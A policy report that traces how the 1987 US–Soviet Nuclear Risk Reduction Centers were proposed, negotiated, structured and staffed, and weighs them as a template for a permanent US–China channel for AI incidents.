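# The 1987 Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a Template for a Permanent US–China AI Risk Channel

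## What a nuclear risk reduction center is, and why it is compared with an AI channel

A nuclear risk reduction center (NRRC) is a 24-hour government office that exchanges messages about weapons and military activity with a matching office in another country. The first two are in the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defense in Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to create them, after several years of pressure from US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, and both offices began work on April 1, 1988. Russia inherited the Moscow office. The American office became the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in 2021.

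On an ordinary day, the American center's work is mostly clerical. A message arrives from Moscow over a dedicated link, a watch officer translates it, and the office passes it to the US agencies that need it. American messages follow the reverse route. Foreign Service officers and civil servants keep the watch, supported by technical staff, according to the State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), citing the American center's director, reports that operators at both ends test the line every two hours and exchange service messages about maintenance. (Rose Gottemoeller was the chief US negotiator of New START, one of the treaties the centers serve, so she writes as a sympathetic insider.) In 2022 the American office sent 1,182 messages under New START and received 891, a total of fewer than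 six a day. If the testing schedule was the same then, the operators tested the line about twice as often as they used it for the treaty.

### Hotline, consultative body, staffed center

A nuclear risk reduction center (NRRC) is not a hotline, and the difference matters for almost all of the rest of this report. People tend to call any emergency link between rival governments a hotline. When the US and China announced a channel for AI incidents in September 2026, for example, the full headline of ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) described it as "nuclear-hotline-style".

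A hotline is a direct link between leaders or defense officials for use in a crisis. The best-known one has connected Washington and Moscow since 1963. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought the two countries close to nuclear war and shown them that ordinary diplomatic communication was too slow. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) retells the Soviet ambassador's recollection that his embassy in Washington gave its cables for Moscow to a telegraph messenger and prayed that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

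The United States and China have two publicly known hotlines, a Beijing–Washington line from 1998 and the Defense Telephone Link between their defense ministries from 2008. The second needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, which is a strange requirement for a crisis line. Even a faster hotline works only if a senior official on one side decides to call and a senior official on the other decides to answer.

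A consultative body is a set of officials who meet on a schedule. The US–China example is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which officers of the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing AI dialogue that borrows from it. Such meetings suit questions that take time, such as what should count as an incident or why an earlier warning caused confusion. They are no use in an emergency between meetings, because nobody is on duty then.

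The staffed center fills that gap with people whose job is to handle messages, most of them routine. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notifications as in essence "preauthorized", meaning the two governments have already settled what the office will send and in what form, so no minister has to make a call each time. The centers differ from the hotline less in their equipment than in who operates the link and what they may send without asking. The official commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* describes the centers' link as very similar to the modernized hotline but separate from it, since the hotline is reserved for heads of government.

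The three forms can overlap. Article 5 of the 1987 agreement requires representatives of the two centers to meet at least once a year, which creates a small consultative body, though it deals only with how the centers function. Writers also disagree about whether the centers are for crises. The official commentary rules out a crisis management role, but *Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) calls them institutions for both preventing and managing crises. The agreement favors the narrower reading, since the word "crisis" appears nowhere in its seven articles, but governments have at times used the centers more freely. The same paper states that the United States and China have no single institution comparable to an NRRC.

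### Notifications and the treaties behind them

The centers' basic task is to exchange notifications, which are messages in an agreed format that one state sends to tell another about a specified event or fact, usually because a treaty requires it. One US–Russian agreement, for instance, obliges each side to give at least 14 days' notice of any major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers. Because the format is fixed, the officer who receives the message knows what kind of information to expect and which agencies need it.

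An ad hoc message is a message that a government chooses to send through the centers when no treaty requires it. The 1987 arrangement allows these messages as a display of "good-will". In the most famous case, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used the center to tell Russia that the heightened alert of US forces was not directed at it.

Both kinds of message can serve as a confidence-building measure, which is an agreed practice that makes a rival's conduct more predictable without limiting its weapons. A standard example is advance notice of a missile test, which keeps the other side from being surprised but doesn't stop the test or change how many missiles a state may own. Witherspoon and colleagues cite an argument from the 1980s that states hostile to arms control may accept such measures because they don't have to give up any weapons. They also cite William Ury,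 a negotiation scholar whose work helped lay the ground for the centers. Ury thought these exchanges were worth having, but he warned that a government can use them to deceive or spy, and that even honest information can make matters worse if it arrives at the wrong moment.

Three treaties account for much of the traffic between Washington and Moscow. The INF Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. START, signed in 1991, limited the two countries' long-range nuclear forces, and New START, signed in 2010 and in force from 2011, did so again. Such limits are hard to trust unless each side knows what weapons the other has and where they are, which changes as factories build new missiles, crews move them, and old ones are destroyed. Each government therefore had to keep the other informed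 of these changes. The State Department lists missile launches, bomber flights, inspections, and the production and elimination of weapons among the subjects of New START notifications. Inspectors could then visit and compare what they saw with what they had been told. Advance notice also makes a missile launch look much less like the start of an attack.

Reagan made a similar link at the signing ceremony (Reagan Library, 1987). He said the centers would carry notifications under existing measures and could play a key role in verifying future arms control agreements. The INF Treaty followed less than three months later and gave the centers work almost immediately, but a new channel can't count on the same luck.

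### Inadvertent and deliberate escalation

The centers are meant to prevent inadvertent escalation, in which an accident, a misreading or the act of a third party moves two governments toward a war that neither has chosen. In September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States, and a single officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided against escalating the alert. That November, the Soviet side misread communications during a NATO exercise, Able Archer 83, as a sign that the Americans might be about to strike, and put some of its forces on higher readiness. The superpowers had also come close to direct conflict in 1973 over a war between third parties, Israel and its Arab neighbors.

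In deliberate escalation, a government raises the danger on purpose to frighten the other side or win something from it. Gottemoeller and Zhukov put Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine in this category. They concede that the centers were not designed to deal with such threats and offered no means of doing so. This is a large concession, but it seems hard to avoid, because a message that clears up a misunderstanding achieves nothing when the other side has understood perfectly well. They still argue that routine messages help officials see the real threats more clearly by identifying innocent events. That seems reasonable, provided the officials believe the messages.

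The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create the centers even though they had different fears. Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that in the early 1980s, American advocates of risk reduction worried mostly about misinterpretation and third parties, while Soviet leaders worried about a direct conflict with an increasingly powerful United States. This suggests that Washington and Beijing may not need to settle on one account of AI danger before they build anything.

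### Why people compare it with an AI channel

In this report, an AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behavior causes or threatens serious harm. The United States and China have published no shared definition. Elmgren and Koh define the term more narrowly, as an event that endangers life or property in a way that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

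Some of these events closely resemble the nuclear accidents that worried people in the 1980s. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous craft that malfunctions, or loses contact with the rest of its swarm, in the South China Sea. The US government would badly want the Chinese military to know that nobody had ordered the craft's actions. Elmgren and Koh add civilian cases, in which criminals might steal the weights of a leading model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and spread them around the world, or a compromised AI system might attack power grids and hospitals in several countries at once. In all of these cases, a government could see the damage well before it knew whether another state had intended it, and a quick factual message from the right office might stop it from guessing wrong.

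Elmgren and Koh consider existing US–China links poorly suited to that job. The links are slow, lack people who can judge what a technical failure means, and have a history of going quiet when relations sour. The two governments also have no agreed procedures for AI. An office with trained staff and regular traffic is an obvious remedy. The American center already has some of what such an office would need, and its work has long extended beyond its original subject. Gamberini (2024), in *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)*, lists chemical weapons and international cyber incidents among the matters it handles around the clock.

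The US center was not built with China in mind. The State Department's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, a page archived in 2020, lists six languages that the watch officers work in, and Chinese is not one of them. A House bill would require the center to have at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate technical arms control material from Mandarin and Russian, according to the summary in Congress Docket's *To establish a National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*.

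Writers also use "the nuclear model" to mean different things. Ruhl draws on the 1963 hotline and a 1971 agreement on reporting nuclear accidents. Godek and Elmgren mean a consultative body. Elmgren and Koh want a notification channel that stays in use between emergencies, and they raise the possibility of an "AI Risk Reduction Center" modeled on the 1987 offices. These three institutions would have different staff and fail in different ways.

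The September 2026 announcement is compatible with all of them. The two governments agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Both official texts quoted by ChinaTechNews use that phrase, although the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where the Chinese side writes "AI". Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported at the time that the one-page Chinese statement on the summit gave few details. Nearly two months later, public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

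The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI incidents but have yet to explain who will be on duty or what they will send. The 1987 centers have had answers to both questions for almost four decades, but those answers developed around treaties that specified what the watch officers had to report. The United States and China have no treaty on AI, so the question is what the 1987 model can offer them without one.

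## From the Nunn–Warner proposal to the 1987 agreement

The senators and former officials who first proposed the centers hoped that Americans and Soviets would work together to prevent nuclear crises, eventually in the same building. The agreement that the two governments signed in September 1987 left out most of that plan and kept little more than offices for treaty messages. Some of the parts left out look more useful for AI than those that were kept.

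### Early proposals for a joint center

By 1982, Senators Gary Hart, Sam Nunn and Henry Jackson had all proposed versions of the idea. That year Nunn, Jackson and John Warner introduced an amendment to the annual defense bill that required the Pentagon to evaluate a list of ways to reduce the risk of nuclear confrontation, including "crisis control centers". According to the State Department's later account, these centers would be in Washington and Moscow and would exchange information on missile launches, nuclear accidents and incidents at sea, in quiet times as well as in emergencies.

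William Perry, a former head of research and engineering at the Pentagon, had a personal reason to like the idea, having lived through a false alarm in which a computer fault at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks, produced a warning of a large Soviet missile strike. According to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*, a Stanford research paper, Perry argued for a joint center at a meeting at Stanford in early 1983. In one possible design he described, each capital would have a station staffed by both Americans and Soviets, who could work out together what had happened after an accident or a false impression of one.

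It's less obvious how this would have helped during Perry's own false alarm. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and an American president would have had to decide within that time whether to believe a Soviet officer's denial.

### The Pentagon's objections

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger answered the amendment on April 11, 1983. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (1984) summarized the reply in its own report, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*. Weinberger favored four other measures:

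- a high-speed facsimile machine for the hotline
- a direct link between the two armed forces
- faster data links between each government and its embassy in the other's capital
- an international agreement to consult if terrorists caused a nuclear incident

President Reagan accepted all four in May. Three were for communications equipment, and none created an office whose staff would work full time on nuclear risk.

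The Pentagon was much less enthusiastic about the centers. It judged a multilateral center in a neutral country infeasible and a US–Soviet one premature. Its officials worried that the Soviets could use a center for espionage and disinformation. They also feared that it would add a "cumbersome, extra layer" to decision-making and slow governments down when they most needed to act quickly.

Another of their objections was more political. They warned that every crisis would automatically come up for discussion through a center, even one that Soviet participation would make worse. In effect, Moscow could use it to raise anything the United States was doing anywhere in the world. This is arguably the Pentagon's shrewdest point, because better security and faster staff would not address it. The only real solution is to limit what the center may discuss, which is roughly what the negotiators did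 four years later.

The Pentagon did leave open the possibility of a center, suggesting that experience with the proposed military link might eventually show how to reduce a center's risks to an acceptable level. But Soviet officials showed little interest in the military link either, so this condition might never have been met.

### The working group and its list of functions

Nunn and Warner had meanwhile set up their own Working Group on Nuclear Risk Reduction, which reported about a year later, in November 1983. Its members were hard to dismiss as naive about the Soviet Union. They included Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser; James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary; Bobby Inman, a former director of the National Security Agency; and Richard Ellis, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear bomber and missile force. Perry also belonged, as did Donald Rice,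 the head of the RAND Corporation; William Hyland, the editor of *Foreign Affairs*; and Barry Blechman, a defense analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

The group praised Reagan's four measures but faulted the administration for leaving out the centers. A faster fax machine did not make anyone responsible for preventing nuclear crises, and the group's members argued that governments could deal with the "crucial political aspects" of controlling a crisis only by giving that job to particular people and facilities.

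The group therefore called for two centers that would operate around the clock, each with direct links to the other and to its own political and military authorities. Each country would also post liaison officers to the other's center, as a first step toward joint staffing. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, the group wanted the staff to watch for anything that might set off a nuclear incident. That is a much more active job than that of today's watch officers, who mostly pass on messages.

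When Nunn turned the proposal into a Senate resolution in early 1984, he listed five possible functions for the centers. Three concerned third parties, meaning other countries or terrorists. The two governments would discuss in advance what to do if a third party used a nuclear weapon. They would stay in close contact during any nuclear threat or incident that a third party caused. They would voluntarily exchange information about events that might let non-state groups acquire nuclear weapons, materials or equipment.

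The other two functions concerned the superpowers themselves. They would tell each other about military activities that might be misunderstood during a crisis, and they would begin a dialogue about their nuclear forces, activities and doctrines, meaning each government's thinking about when and how it would use its weapons. Talks on doctrine need senior people and a lot of time, unlike sending notice of a missile test.

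The third-party functions on the list are the closest to current worries about AI. If criminals stole the weights of a powerful model, the United States and China would be in much the same position as two nuclear powers that learned of a missing warhead. Neither would have caused the problem, and both would want to know what the other knew. The 1983 proposal covered the case of a missing warhead, but the 1987 agreement did not.

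### Whether the group reported before or after the war scares

Accounts of the centers often connect them with the war scares of autumn 1983, but the order of events has become confused. Gottemoeller and Zhukov say the working group reported several months before the scares, which makes its warning look prophetic. But the Senate committee, writing less than six months after the report's release, dated that release to November 23, 1983.

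By then all the scares were over. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, and the Soviet false alarm had come on September 26. The NATO exercise Able Archer 83 had run from November 7 to 11, according to after-action reports published by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The working group reported twelve days after the exercise ended. Its report also could not have been written much earlier in the year, because the members commended the administration for measures that Weinberger had sent to Congress only in April.

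The senators' amendment dates from 1982, and the group had been at work for about a year when it reported, so the scares didn't necessarily prompt the proposal, even though the report came after them. The group's members also can't have known much about the scares. Only the airliner incident was common knowledge. The false alarm was a Soviet secret, and US intelligence agencies did not thoroughly examine Soviet leaders' fear until 1990.

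Gottemoeller and Zhukov also argue that the crises of 1983 gave the senators fresh momentum for their 1984 resolution. The general tension after the airliner was shot down may have done so. But the committee that considered the resolution cited regional conflicts, state-sponsored terrorism and "current strains" between the superpowers as reasons for urgency, and mentioned neither the airliner nor the exercise. On the American side, Perry's NORAD alarm is a better-documented motive than anything that happened that autumn.

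The scares may have mattered more in Moscow. Anatoly Chernyaev, then a senior Communist Party official, read the transcript of a tense exchange between the two foreign ministers about the airliner. He wrote in his diary that the whole world could fall victim, within minutes, to one superpower leader's nervous breakdown. Chernyaev later became Mikhail Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser, and Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that his thoughts in 1983 may have contributed to the Soviet search for nuclear restraints. That is speculative, but it would help explain why the Soviet government, which had been cool toward new military links in 1984, agreed to discuss risk reduction centers in 1985.

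### Senate Resolution 329

Nunn introduced Senate Resolution 329 on February 1, 1984, with Warner and three other senators as original cosponsors. It expressed the Senate's support for the centers and urged Reagan to negotiate them with the Soviet Union, but it could not compel him to. In a letter dated April 3, the day before the committee's hearing, the State Department argued that Reagan's four measures would together do much of what the senators wanted from a center. The administration preferred to explore those "first steps" more fully before adding another proposal to the talks.

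The Senate committee disagreed and approved the resolution on April 10 without objection. Its main reply was that time might be running out, which answers the State Department's case for delay. The committee described the Pentagon's fears of espionage and disinformation but did not respond to them.

The committee gave more attention to who would run the American center. The working group had deliberately left this question open because Nunn thought it should be settled in negotiations within the government and with the Soviets. Senator Claiborne Pell added language that put the centers under both diplomatic and defense authorities. He also wanted the committee to state that the US center should answer to the Secretary of State, since its staff might handle very sensitive discussions and even negotiations. The committee agreed but insisted that it did not want to start a bureaucratic fight.

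The American center opened in the State Department, as Pell had wanted. Its mandate never included the sensitive discussions that had justified placing it there.

### How Blechman and Krepon answered the objections

People close to the working group published fuller replies to the Pentagon in 1986. Barry Blechman and Michael Krepon (1986), in a CSIS study also titled *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, argued that no institution in either country was dedicated to reducing nuclear risk, and that officials with other responsibilities would always have something more pressing to do. A permanent office would keep the work going and, they hoped, give it some protection when relations between the governments soured.

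Blechman and Krepon replied that the risks of espionage, disinformation and confusing signals were already present in US–Soviet relations and that professional officials could manage them. This argument is not very strong by itself, because a Soviet officer with a desk in a Washington crisis office would have had a new opportunity for espionage and disinformation.

Blechman and Krepon's changes to the design were more persuasive. They recommended separate centers, each with its own national staff. Liaison officers from the other country's embassy could visit only under escort. In a crisis, leaders would keep using diplomats and the hotline, and the centers would only supply technical information. They thought it unwise to use the centers to settle any substantive dispute. Because the centers would have no part in decisions, they were unlikely to become the extra layer that the Pentagon feared,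 and they would give Moscow much less opportunity to insert itself into every crisis.

They also proposed that the centers start mainly as a "clearinghouse" for information that could prevent suspicion, such as the notices of military activity that existing agreements required. The centers could also host the annual review of the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea. Joint planning for nuclear terrorism would begin once the staffs had some experience. The foreign and defense ministers of both countries would meet every year to set the centers' agenda.

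The proposal's supporters had already made it much smaller than the 1983 version, but it still called for a larger institution than the one the governments built.

### The negotiations of 1985 to 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev took up the American proposal at their first summit, in Geneva in November 1985, but agreed only to have experts explore it. A year and a half earlier, the Reagan administration had asked the Senate to wait, and it isn't entirely clear what changed. The Stimson Center, which has republished the 1986 study, credits Nunn and Warner with helping to persuade the administration. The 1984 US–Soviet agreement to upgrade the hotline probably also helped, because it made it harder to argue that the centers should wait until the first steps had been taken.

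The talks took only six days of meetings, three of them formal negotiations. The official commentary on the agreement lists informal expert meetings in Geneva on May 5–6 and August 25, 1986. At Reykjavik that October, Reagan and Gorbachev said they were satisfied with the progress and approved formal negotiations, which took place in Geneva on January 13 and May 3–4, 1987.

The White House announced the result the next day (Reagan Library, 1987). Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, and Robert Linhard of the White House staff had led the American delegation, and Ambassador Alexei Obukhov had led the Soviet one. The Pentagon, where Perle worked, had called a US–Soviet center premature in 1983. The White House described the agreement as a practical way to reduce the risk of conflict from accident, misinterpretation or miscalculation, and did not mention terrorists or talks on doctrine.

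Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in Washington on September 15. Both governments presented it as a step toward larger treaties. The agreement was generally considered modest, as in the Los Angeles Times headline "Reagan, Soviet Aide OK Modest Nuclear Accord."

Washington had argued about the centers for three years before the Geneva summit, and that may explain why six days were enough. By 1986, Americans had already worked through what the centers might do, what could go wrong and which functions could wait. The United States and China, by contrast, have announced an AI channel before explaining what it should carry.

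### Who narrowed the mandate

The signed agreement kept little of the senators' list. It required the centers to carry notices of ballistic missile launches, which was only part of one of the five functions on the list, exchanging information about military activities that could be misunderstood. Either side could also send other messages, so the two governments could have used the link during a terrorist incident, but they had no obligation to do so and no agreed plan for it. The agreement dropped joint staffing and the regular talks on doctrine.

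According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, several American commentators suspected that the Reagan administration had cut the proposal down to limit Congress's influence over the negotiations. The suspicion was reasonable, because Congress had pressed the idea on a reluctant executive branch, and a center that held regular talks on nuclear doctrine would have given the senators who invented it a strong claim to be consulted.

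Declassified CIA reports from the time, found by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, suggest instead that Moscow wanted the narrower scope. In the exploratory meetings, the US delegation proposed "various roles for such centers", including notifications of military exercises, while the Soviet delegation insisted that the centers should at first deal only with nuclear matters. These reports deserve some weight. The CIA was describing its own government's conduct, but in internal papers it had less reason to flatter the administration than a press officer would.

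Still, the CIA reports explain less than they seem to. A rule that the centers must stick to nuclear matters would exclude ordinary military exercises, but not nuclear terrorism or talks on nuclear doctrine. There must have been another reason for dropping or postponing those. Blechman and Krepon had already recommended leaving terrorism until later. Joint staffing was dropped because the centers would contain sensitive equipment, such as military communications, the Los Angeles Times reported at the signing. This was close to the Pentagon's earlier worry about espionage, although Soviet officers presumably did not want Americans near their equipment either.

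The evidence fits shared responsibility better than an account that blames one side. Moscow kept out conventional military activity, and security concerns ruled out a joint staff. It remains unclear who removed the talks on doctrine. The critics may be right that the administration did, but suspicions about its motives do not prove what it did in Geneva.

The Soviet restriction was the least durable of these limits, since the centers later took on conventional, chemical and cyber notifications. The agreement allowed the two governments to change the list of notifications as they reached new agreements, but it had no similar provision for adding a dialogue on doctrine.

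### Whether the narrow role was a failure

Blechman was among those disappointed. In April 1988, the month the centers opened, he published "A Minimal Reduction of a Major Risk" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Gottemoeller and Zhukov list it among the criticisms that the administration had fallen short of the original vision.

They counter this by citing Blechman's own 1986 study with Krepon, in which the two expected most of the centers' activities to be technical and to take place before any crisis began. Gottemoeller and Zhukov conclude that the governments had kept the core of the Nunn–Warner plan. They also cite a 1987 National Academies study, *Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, which judged that the centers "might function more effectively for crisis avoidance" than for managing a crisis already under way.

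The quotation from 1986 is fair, but it doesn't really answer Blechman. He and Krepon had recommended starting with the clearinghouse and having ministers meet every year to decide what to add. The governments built the clearinghouse but left out the annual meetings. Someone who had wanted the clearinghouse as a first stage could reasonably be disappointed that the agreement provided for no second stage.

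A better argument for the narrow role comes from the Pentagon's objections. An office that only passes on agreed information doesn't slow down a president's decisions or give a rival a say in unrelated disputes. It also has few secrets worth stealing beyond its communications equipment. With each function they left out, the governments removed a reason for somebody in Washington or Moscow to oppose the centers. This probably made the agreement possible, but it also left the centers with no assigned role in the emergencies that had worried Nunn and Warner most.

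Gottemoeller and Zhukov defend the centers' narrow role, but they would now like to restore some of the original plan. They propose a wider network of centers, linking the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, to host the kind of continuing dialogue on nuclear doctrines, forces and activities that the working group suggested in 1983. They report that some Russian experts have similar ideas and see the 1987 agreement as a possible basis for consultations that go beyond maintaining the link.

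## How the two centers are set up, staffed and connected

The two governments put the parts of the Nunn–Warner plan they kept into seven short articles and two protocols. The articles let each government make most decisions about running its own center. The second protocol is much stricter and even specifies the size of the floppy disks.

### The seven articles

Article 1 of the agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists has posted in full, requires each government to establish a national center in its capital. Each center acts for its own government and under its control, so neither government can give orders to the other's staff. Article 2 requires both governments to use the centers for the notifications listed in Protocol I, which they can change as they reach relevant new agreements. Article 3 provides for a special fax link between the centers.

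Article 4 lets each side staff its center as it sees fit, as long as the center functions normally. It sets no minimum number of staff and requires no particular rank or expertise. No article requires a 24-hour watch. The closest provision is a promise in Protocol II to take all possible measures to keep the equipment and the link in continuous operation. The White House announced in March 1988 that the centers would run around the clock, so the American side at least treated this as understood. But a government that reduced its night shift could reasonably argue that it was still complying.

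Article 5 requires the yearly meetings between the centers' representatives, and Article 6 leaves each side's duties under other agreements unchanged. Under Article 7, the agreement took effect on the day the ministers signed it, so the centers did not have to wait for a Senate ratification vote. The same article gives the agreement no end date. Either government can leave with 12 months' written notice, without giving a reason.

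The agreement created two offices and a link between them, then moved existing notices onto this system. Any new duty to share information with the other side had to come from a separate treaty. An AI channel that copied the agreement's seven articles word for word would therefore have staff and equipment but no messages that either side had to send.

### Protocol I and the first messages

Protocol I assigned the centers two kinds of ballistic missile launch notices. One kind came from the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war and the other from the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, according to the Federation of American Scientists' text of *Protocol I to the Agreement Between the United States of America* (1987).

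The 1971 agreement also covers nuclear accidents, but Protocol I took only the launch notices from it. A government that had an accident with a nuclear weapon could report it through the centers, but Protocol I did not require it to use them. This is an important gap in the centers as a model for AI, because an accident report is much closer to an AI incident report than a launch notice is. Governments plan their launches and know all about them, but they usually report an accident before anyone fully understands what went wrong.

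Article 2 of the protocol covers the content of messages in one sentence, which leaves the two sides to agree on their scope and format. The formats came later, mostly with the treaties.

The goodwill clause in Article 3 lets either side send any other communication "at its own discretion", on any subject. The sender doesn't need the other side's permission, and the receiver has no duty to reply. This makes the clause very flexible, but a senior official has to decide at the time that each message is worth sending. Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, made that decision on September 11, 2001.

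Under Article 4, all communications over the link are confidential unless both sides agree otherwise, and so are the procedures for sending them. The agreement itself was never secret. In *Letter Dated 8 March 1988 Addressed to the President of the Conference*, Friedersdorf (1988) asked the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, to issue it as an official document. The confidentiality rule should make it easier to admit an embarrassing mistake, because the other government has promised not to publish the admission. It also makes the centers hard to study from outside, because researchers can count the messages but can seldom read them.

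### Protocol II and the fax link

The second protocol, an engineering document, calls for two satellite circuits between the centers, one through Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, and the other through the Soviet Statsionar system. With two circuits, neither government had to depend entirely on satellites the other might control, and the centers would stay connected if one circuit failed.

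Each circuit had to send and receive 4,800 bits per second at the same time. At that speed, a two-megabyte photograph would take nearly an hour, but the circuit could handle a typed page or a simple diagram, which was all that a launch notice required.

In rough outline, an operator in Washington who wanted to send a message first typed a note to the operator in Moscow to arrange the transmission. The note went over the "orderwire", a text line that shared the link with the fax machine. The Washington operator then fed the page into the fax machine. A security device combined the digital signal with random data from a 5¼-inch floppy disk, and the result went out by satellite. In Moscow, a matching device used the same random data to recover the page. A printer recorded what the operators typed to each other.

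This kind of encryption is simple, and if the data on the disk are truly random, stay secret and are used only once, an eavesdropper can't recover the message however much computing power they have. It probably also suited both governments politically, because neither had to show the other the ciphers that protected its own secrets. But somebody has to deliver the disks. Each side supplied them to the other through its embassy, so a link meant to work when relations were at their worst depended on an embassy staying open, or at least on having enough disks in stock.

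The two centers had to use fax terminals of the same make and model. The Soviet center sent its messages in Russian and the American center in English, which left translation to the receiving side. This rule lets the sender transmit at once and control the exact wording, and the receiver doesn't have to trust a rival's translation. But it only works if the receiving office has somebody on duty who can read the sender's language.

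The protocol also saved a lot of work by adopting the hotline's type of equipment, its maintenance procedures and, with any necessary changes, its operating procedures. The United States sold the Soviet Union equipment, security devices and spare parts. Each government bought and maintained its own terminals, and technical experts from both countries were to work out how to divide the remaining expenses.

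The centers began regular operations only about six and a half months after the agreement was signed, and the borrowed technology must have helped. Shultz and Shevardnadze opened the American center on March 22, 1988, when the two centers exchanged their first message. According to the State Department, the Americans sent their first treaty notification on April 6, five days after regular operations began, and received the first Soviet one on June 2.

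### Reagan's directive and the American leadership

The agreement let Reagan decide what kind of office the American center would be. He did so in National Security Decision Directive 301 (NSDD-301), which the State Department dates to February 22, 1988. The stated purpose was to provide a "permanent, rapid, reliable, and private means" of sending agreed notifications. The directive also barred the center from having a crisis role or replacing existing channels.

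In the directive, the White House (1988) put the center in the State Department under a director with the rank of assistant secretary. The department would nominate the director for the president's approval. A staff director from the State Department would manage the center day to day. The Defense Department would supply a deputy staff director, preferably a senior military officer with relevant operational experience.

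The US center's first director, H. Allen Holmes, was already assistant secretary of state for politico-military affairs and kept that post, according to the statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). He could get the attention of other senior officials, while a full-time staff director ran the center. A military officer served as the staff director's deputy, two levels below Holmes, and presumably helped the staff understand what they were reading and whom to call at the Pentagon. Some proposals for an AI channel copy this arrangement as a civilian director with a military deputy, which leaves out the staff director between them.

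The directive also specified who would pay, but nothing else about funding. The State Department had to staff the center and train its people. The Defense Department would provide the deputy at its own expense but charge the State Department for technical help with the link. The director could ask other agencies to lend officers for free. These details are probably important, because agencies are usually more willing to be consulted by a new office than to pay for it.

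The center's place within the State Department has changed. Holmes's bureau was Politico-Military Affairs, but by 2012 the center belonged to the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance. *Office of the Geographer and Global Issues*, an unofficial copy of what appears to be State Department text, lists it under the department's intelligence bureau. An intelligence bureau would be an awkward place for an office whose messages a rival is supposed to take at face value, but an unofficial copy is weak evidence that the center moved there.

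Two members of the House of Representatives want to put the center's position into law. NSDD-301 and the 2021 memorandum that renamed the center are both presidential directives, which a later president can replace. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8086* (2026), introduced in March, would establish the center by statute and have it report directly to the under secretary for arms control and international security. It would also require a protocol for working with other agencies, including liaison roles.

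The bill does not mention AI, but it would let the center handle notifications under confidence-building agreements with foreign governments and let the under secretary assign the center other duties. An AI agreement with China could plausibly fit under either provision.

### The watch

The watch officers who translate the messages and the people who run the equipment come from different parts of the State Department. Communications officers from the department's information technology bureau operate the satellite and internet links under a Foreign Service branch chief. The department describes this as a long and fruitful collaboration. Such self-assessments tend to be favorable, but the division of labor makes sense because a good translator of missile terminology may not know how to repair an encrypted link.

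Besides passing on messages, the center's staff advise on operating procedures and training, and they take part in international negotiations as experts on notifications. The people who will handle a new type of message can therefore point out problems before diplomats agree to it.

The State Department's 2012 description gives neither the size of the staff nor the budget, but working hours imply a minimum staff size. A week has 168 hours, so filling one post around the clock takes more than four people working 40 hours each, and in practice at least five to cover leave and illness. A center that always has one watch officer and one communications officer on duty therefore needs about ten people, not counting managers.

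H.R. 8086, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would keep a Mandarin and Russian linguist on duty at all times. Read literally, this means one person who speaks both languages, so by the same arithmetic the center would need at least five such people, who are probably hard to find. It could presumably use two linguists per shift instead, but that would double the number of posts. None of the linguists would need to know anything about AI, so an AI channel would require more training or staff.

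The operators on watch routinely test the line every two hours. The tests involve "human contact", as Gottemoeller and Zhukov put it, so they check both that the equipment works and that somebody is awake at the other end. If a circuit fails unnoticed, the operators should find out within about two hours, rather than when they have something urgent to send. This is one of the easiest parts of the design to adopt, because it requires no weapons treaty and reveals no secrets. Two governments could start doing it even if they agreed on nothing else.

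What happens after a message arrives is harder to judge. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest that researchers could examine how quickly routine messages are translated and reach other agencies. That would be a much better measure of the office than the number of messages it handles, since a notice that sits in an inbox for a day isn't much use. They also point out that fast delivery reduces risk only if the people who read the message react sensibly.

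### Different hosts and the route a message takes

Article 1 requires each country to put its center in its capital but does not say which agency should host it. Washington chose the State Department and Moscow chose its defense ministry, so the same message takes a different route through each government.

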